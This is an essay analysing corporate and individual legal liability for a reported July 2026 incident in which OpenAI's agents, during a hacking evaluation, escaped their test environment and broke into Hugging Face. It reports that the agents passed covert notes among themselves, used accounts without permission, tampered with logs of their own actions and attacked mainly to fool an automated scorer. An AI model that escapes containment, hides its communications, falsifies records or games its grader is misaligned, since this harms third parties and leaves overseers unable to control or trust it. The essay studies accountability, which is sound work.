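OpenAI staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the leaders who handled security incidents apparently did not hear about those signs. Prosecutors have not charged anyone, but the public record is detailed enough to assess how each liability regime would apply to the case.

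OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. It switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the full extent of that ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models. The models, working as hundreds of separate agents, escaped. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company without permission. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, explains that the agents already knew how to produce answers to the hacking test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

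### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave each other notes on an internal system and reach the internet without permission | An internal team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to a hacking evaluation whose agents are sharing notes | On-call staff, who advise that the evaluation need not stop |
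| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders find the internal system compromised and rebuild it | Responders and their leaders, though OpenAI says the leaders were unaware of the notes |
| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume | OpenAI has not said who approved this |
| July 8–13 | Agents get back online and break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces the attack, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | Hugging Face, which does not yet know whose agents they were |
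| July 19–21 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face and then the public | Security staff, then executives |

The on-call staff's advice on June 27 is easier to excuse than the restart on July 7. In June they had seen suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network but no sign of an attack on anyone else. By July 7 the company had found that one of its internal systems was compromised. Responders had fixed the flaws they knew about and told the software's maker, but they do not seem to have asked why the agents had been exploring the network. It is unclear how far they realised that the agents were responsible, although they revoked the agents' credentials.

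OpenAI published two assessments of its own conduct on August 26. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". The second wording would be much more useful to a lawyer suing for negligence, though OpenAI qualified both statements as made with hindsight.

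### What the record leaves out about executives

OpenAI's technical report names no executive, and it mentions executives only after the agents' activity came to light, when response teams began reporting to them. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote on X, referring to early July, that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". WIRED asked OpenAI why the staff who knew had not told him and other leaders, and a spokesperson repeated the line about hindsight. Greg Brockman, the company's president, avoided journalists' questions in July because the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

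Outside investigators could have filled this gap, but OpenAI limited what they examined. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices over six days. They focused on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. According to their statement, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

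The public therefore does not know who approved testing with fewer safeguards, who could have overruled the on-call staff, or what Sam Altman knew before July 19, all of which a court would want to know. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw OpenAI's review, so its members may know the answers.

Staff have complained for years about pressure to ship. In 2024, OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In 2025, testers told the Financial Times that they were getting days to test new models, down from months, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. These accounts make it plausible that staff felt they should avoid delays. But they concern public launches, and OpenAI never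 planned to release the model that did most of the damage. No public account connects the on-call decision of June 27 to a deadline.

### Subpoenas but no lawsuit

Hugging Face called in the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Hugging Face did not sue. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for details of the hack that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

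State officials have been more aggressive. Attorneys general from 15 states wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve evidence. On August 24 Alabama subpoenaed the company to find out whether it had broken state consumer protection law (Gold (2026), in *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). That law does not fit the case well, because the intrusion did not affect OpenAI's customers. Alabama might have to argue that OpenAI misled them about how safely it tests its models.

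California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the start of October. Attorney General Rob Bonta said developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball also notes press reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. OpenAI said on September 30 that it had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models.

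Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Delaware followed with a probe in November, a year after it approved OpenAI's reorganisation. Delaware may be better placed than other states to ask about individuals. It imposed safety duties on OpenAI's directors as a condition of that approval, so it has a reason to ask what the directors knew about internal testing and what they did about it.

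None of these investigations appears to have led to charges or penalties so far.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion to the government. California, New York and Illinois define the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt.

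The fourth kind, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, is harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have been deceptive, or might just have used every available means to solve the task. Any deception arguably took place outside a test designed to provoke it, because the company was testing hacking skills, not trying to provoke a real attack. Arnold and Llerena thought the required increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to prove, since the intrusion fell far short of mass deaths or $1 billion in damage.

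They wrote in July, a month before METR and Redwood reported that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. That finding makes it harder to deny that the agents were deceptive, but they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and the question of catastrophic risk remains. California officials agreed that no report was due. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told the same outlet he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered it.

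OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but it may not have had to. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the AI Act's duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never did that with the research model. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours, and three of its four reporting triggers would apply even if no harm occurred, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

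California has another route under SB 53, because a large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. AI safety experts told Fortune in July that the models might have crossed into a risk category in which OpenAI's policies required it to pause development. The agents seem to have met much of the definition of Critical hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could reply that the agents had far more computing power and time than usual, that Hugging Face may not be the kind of well-protected system the framework describes, or that this part of its policies is not enforceable under SB 53. Even if California won, the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation.

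### Would ordinary criminal law reach OpenAI?

No court has applied any of the regimes below to the intrusion. The conclusions about guilt, defences, penalties and deterrence are inferences from the public record and the rules described earlier.

To convict OpenAI under respondeat superior, prosecutors would have to find an employee who had committed a crime, and there is no sign that anyone at the company wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

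The case against OpenAI is stronger if a court combines what different employees knew. By July 7, one team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, on-call staff had traced an alert to a hacking test, and responders had found an internal system compromised. A court might conclude that OpenAI as a whole was aware of a serious risk, which could amount to recklessness but would fall far short of intent to hack Hugging Face.

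A concealment charge like the one against Uber's Joe Sullivan also looks weak, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found evidence of its agents' involvement and told the public the next day. Unless investigators find something new, there will probably be no penalty.

This regime probably would not have changed the on-call staff's advice, because letting a test continue was not a crime and even a cautious lawyer would have struggled to explain how it could become one.

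### Would OpenAI be guilty of failing to prevent the harm?

Slabe's proposed offence fits the facts much better because it does not require anyone at OpenAI to have intended the break-in, and the trial would be mainly about the company's precautions.

OpenAI would have a respectable defence. It had isolated the tests, and its monitoring tool detected the agents in June. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, and responders repaired the ones they found within two days. OpenAI could also point out that other developers had missed the same risk, since Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar intrusions by their own models.

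Prosecutors would probably have the better argument, because OpenAI already had a precaution that it did not use in these evaluations. It was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and of most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors have improved since July, so the estimate may overstate how well the older version would have worked. But it is hard to see why a company would monitor agents writing code but not agents practising cyberattacks.

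The harm might be too small for a prosecution. Neither company appears to have published a figure for the damage, and a threshold written for catastrophes would exclude the intrusion. If the threshold were low enough, a court could fine OpenAI and put it on probation with supervised changes to its testing.

The offence could have affected the June decision only indirectly. An employee on call on Saturday, June 27, was unlikely to weigh the company's criminal liability before answering an alert. But the offence would have given OpenAI's lawyers a reason to insist on monitoring and on clear rules for stopping a test, and either might have led to a different response.

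### Which officer could have prevented it?

The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies only if the company has committed a crime, so legislators would first have to enact Slabe's offence or a similar one. Prosecutors could then charge an executive who had authority over internal testing or over the response to security incidents.

Such an executive could be liable even if nobody had told them about the agents' notes, because failing to use their power to prevent the offence would be enough. There is no public evidence that Stuckey, for example, could have stopped the evaluation, so it would be wrong to assume that he was the right defendant.

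The best defence is that nobody can prevent agents from exploiting an unknown flaw. Even if that is true, someone could have postponed the test. The July restart would be the most damaging fact for the defence. The compromise OpenAI found on July 5 was a warning about its test environment, much like the first letter John Park received about rats, at least for the people who knew about it.

If courts required negligence, as Judge Gruender did for the DeCosters, a jury would ask whether a reasonable executive would have made sure such warnings were escalated. A conviction would be possible but far from certain. Since nobody was hurt, the sentence would probably be probation or a fine, which OpenAI might pay.

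The doctrine also puts junior staff at risk of prosecution. If the on-call employees had the authority to stop the evaluation, prosecutors could argue they had the power to prevent the offence. OpenAI wrote only that they "advised" that the evaluation did not have to stop, which may mean someone else had the final say. A prosecutor would need to establish who had that authority before charging anyone.

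An executive who feared prosecution might have set up a better escalation process before June. But the June 27 advice would have been different only if that executive had thought specifically about internal tests, and AI companies focus mostly on public releases.

### What a named senior manager would have had to do

Before the tests began, a senior manager regime would have identified the person to question. The obvious candidate is a manager responsible for all internal use of unreleased models. Since the intrusion, press reports have suggested that responsibility for catastrophic risks at OpenAI has become more scattered. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* reports that senior staff in separate teams took over different areas of the work around the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* raises the concern that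 regulators can no longer point to one team that owned the decision, but also notes that security organisations often put risk analysts beside engineers for good reasons.

A regulator would have to show that OpenAI had broken a rule, such as a requirement to contain dangerous models during tests, and that the manager had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The manager could say that the environment had passed its checks, the alarm had worked, and trained responders had investigated the alert. Those steps might be enough to excuse the decision in June.

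They would be less convincing for the restart. A regulator could ask whether the manager had found out what the agents were doing before the outage, and whether anyone had spoken to the team that saw them on the internet in May. A manager who approved the July restart based on a technical repair could be in a similar position to Carlos Abarca, who relied on an unchecked assurance at TSB.

The fine might be small. A manager who earned $2 million a year and settled early would pay $210,000 under the formula that British regulators applied to Abarca. A ban from similar jobs would hurt more, but regulators might not seek one for an honest misjudgment.

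This regime would have had the best chance of changing what happened on June 27, because the manager would have had to decide in advance which alerts could stop a test. OpenAI has since written such rules. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June 27 alarm was real, so that rule would have stopped the evaluation if OpenAI had classed the alert as most severe. OpenAI would then have had two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face to work out what the agents' notes meant.

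The company also promised to clarify who can pause a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that this had been unclear. But OpenAI made these changes without a senior manager regime, and TSB's migration failed even though the bank was subject to one. Naming a manager would have made it somebody's job to write the rules earlier, but it would not have guaranteed good rules.

### Could a whistleblower have stopped the tests?

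Suppose an employee on the team that saw agents reach the internet in May had wanted to warn California's Attorney General. SB 53 would have protected the report as a warning of danger only if the employee worked on critical safety risks and had reasonable cause to believe that the agents posed a catastrophic risk. The team had only seen agents leave notes and go online to complete tasks, which would hardly have suggested more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The employee would have been safer reporting that OpenAI had broken its own framework, if they could point to a specific violation.

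OpenAI's internal channel would have been easier to use, since an employee needs only good faith to report through it. A report made on May 26 would have left 43 days for someone to see it before the agents got back online on July 8. But the law requires the company to share such reports with directors only once a quarter, so the directors might not have seen the warning until after the break-in.

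Better whistleblower protection would probably not have changed the on-call staff's advice, because it does little for employees who do not realise there is anything to report. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone was afraid to speak. The staff who saw the warning signs seem to have misunderstood them or assumed that somebody else was dealing with them.

It may matter more for what the public learns afterwards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI has fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. According to Duball, one of them confirmed that they were the company's contact for METR and Redwood during their review. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

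No one can judge the dismissals without knowing what the employees shared. But SB 53 would probably not protect them for telling METR or Redwood, because outside evaluators are not on its list of people who can receive a protected report. It might have protected them if they had sent the same information to the Attorney General. If an employee won a retaliation claim, OpenAI could face a state fine of up to $10,000 per violation, besides whatever a court awarded the employee.

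### The five regimes side by side

The judgments in the table about defences, penalties and the June decision are inferences, and new evidence from the state investigations could change them.

| Regime | Who would answer | What the other side must prove | Best defence | Likely penalty | Would it have changed the June decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate crime | OpenAI | An employee's intentional crime | Nobody intended a break-in | None | No |
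| Failure-to-prevent offence (proposed) | OpenAI | Its models caused enough harm | Isolated tests, unknown flaws and quick repairs | A fine and supervised changes | Possibly, through better monitoring |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine (needs a new offence) | An executive with power over internal testing | The company's offence and the executive's power to prevent it | Nobody could have prevented it | A fine or probation | Possibly, through earlier escalation rules |
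| Senior manager regime (needs a new law) | The manager named for internal use | A broken rule and a lack of reasonable steps | Working alarms and trained responders | About $210,000 on an income of $2 million | More likely than under the others |
| SB 53's whistleblower rules | OpenAI, for retaliation only | The report contributed to the punishment | It would have punished the employee anyway, for legitimate reasons | Up to $10,000 per violation, plus any court award | Probably not |
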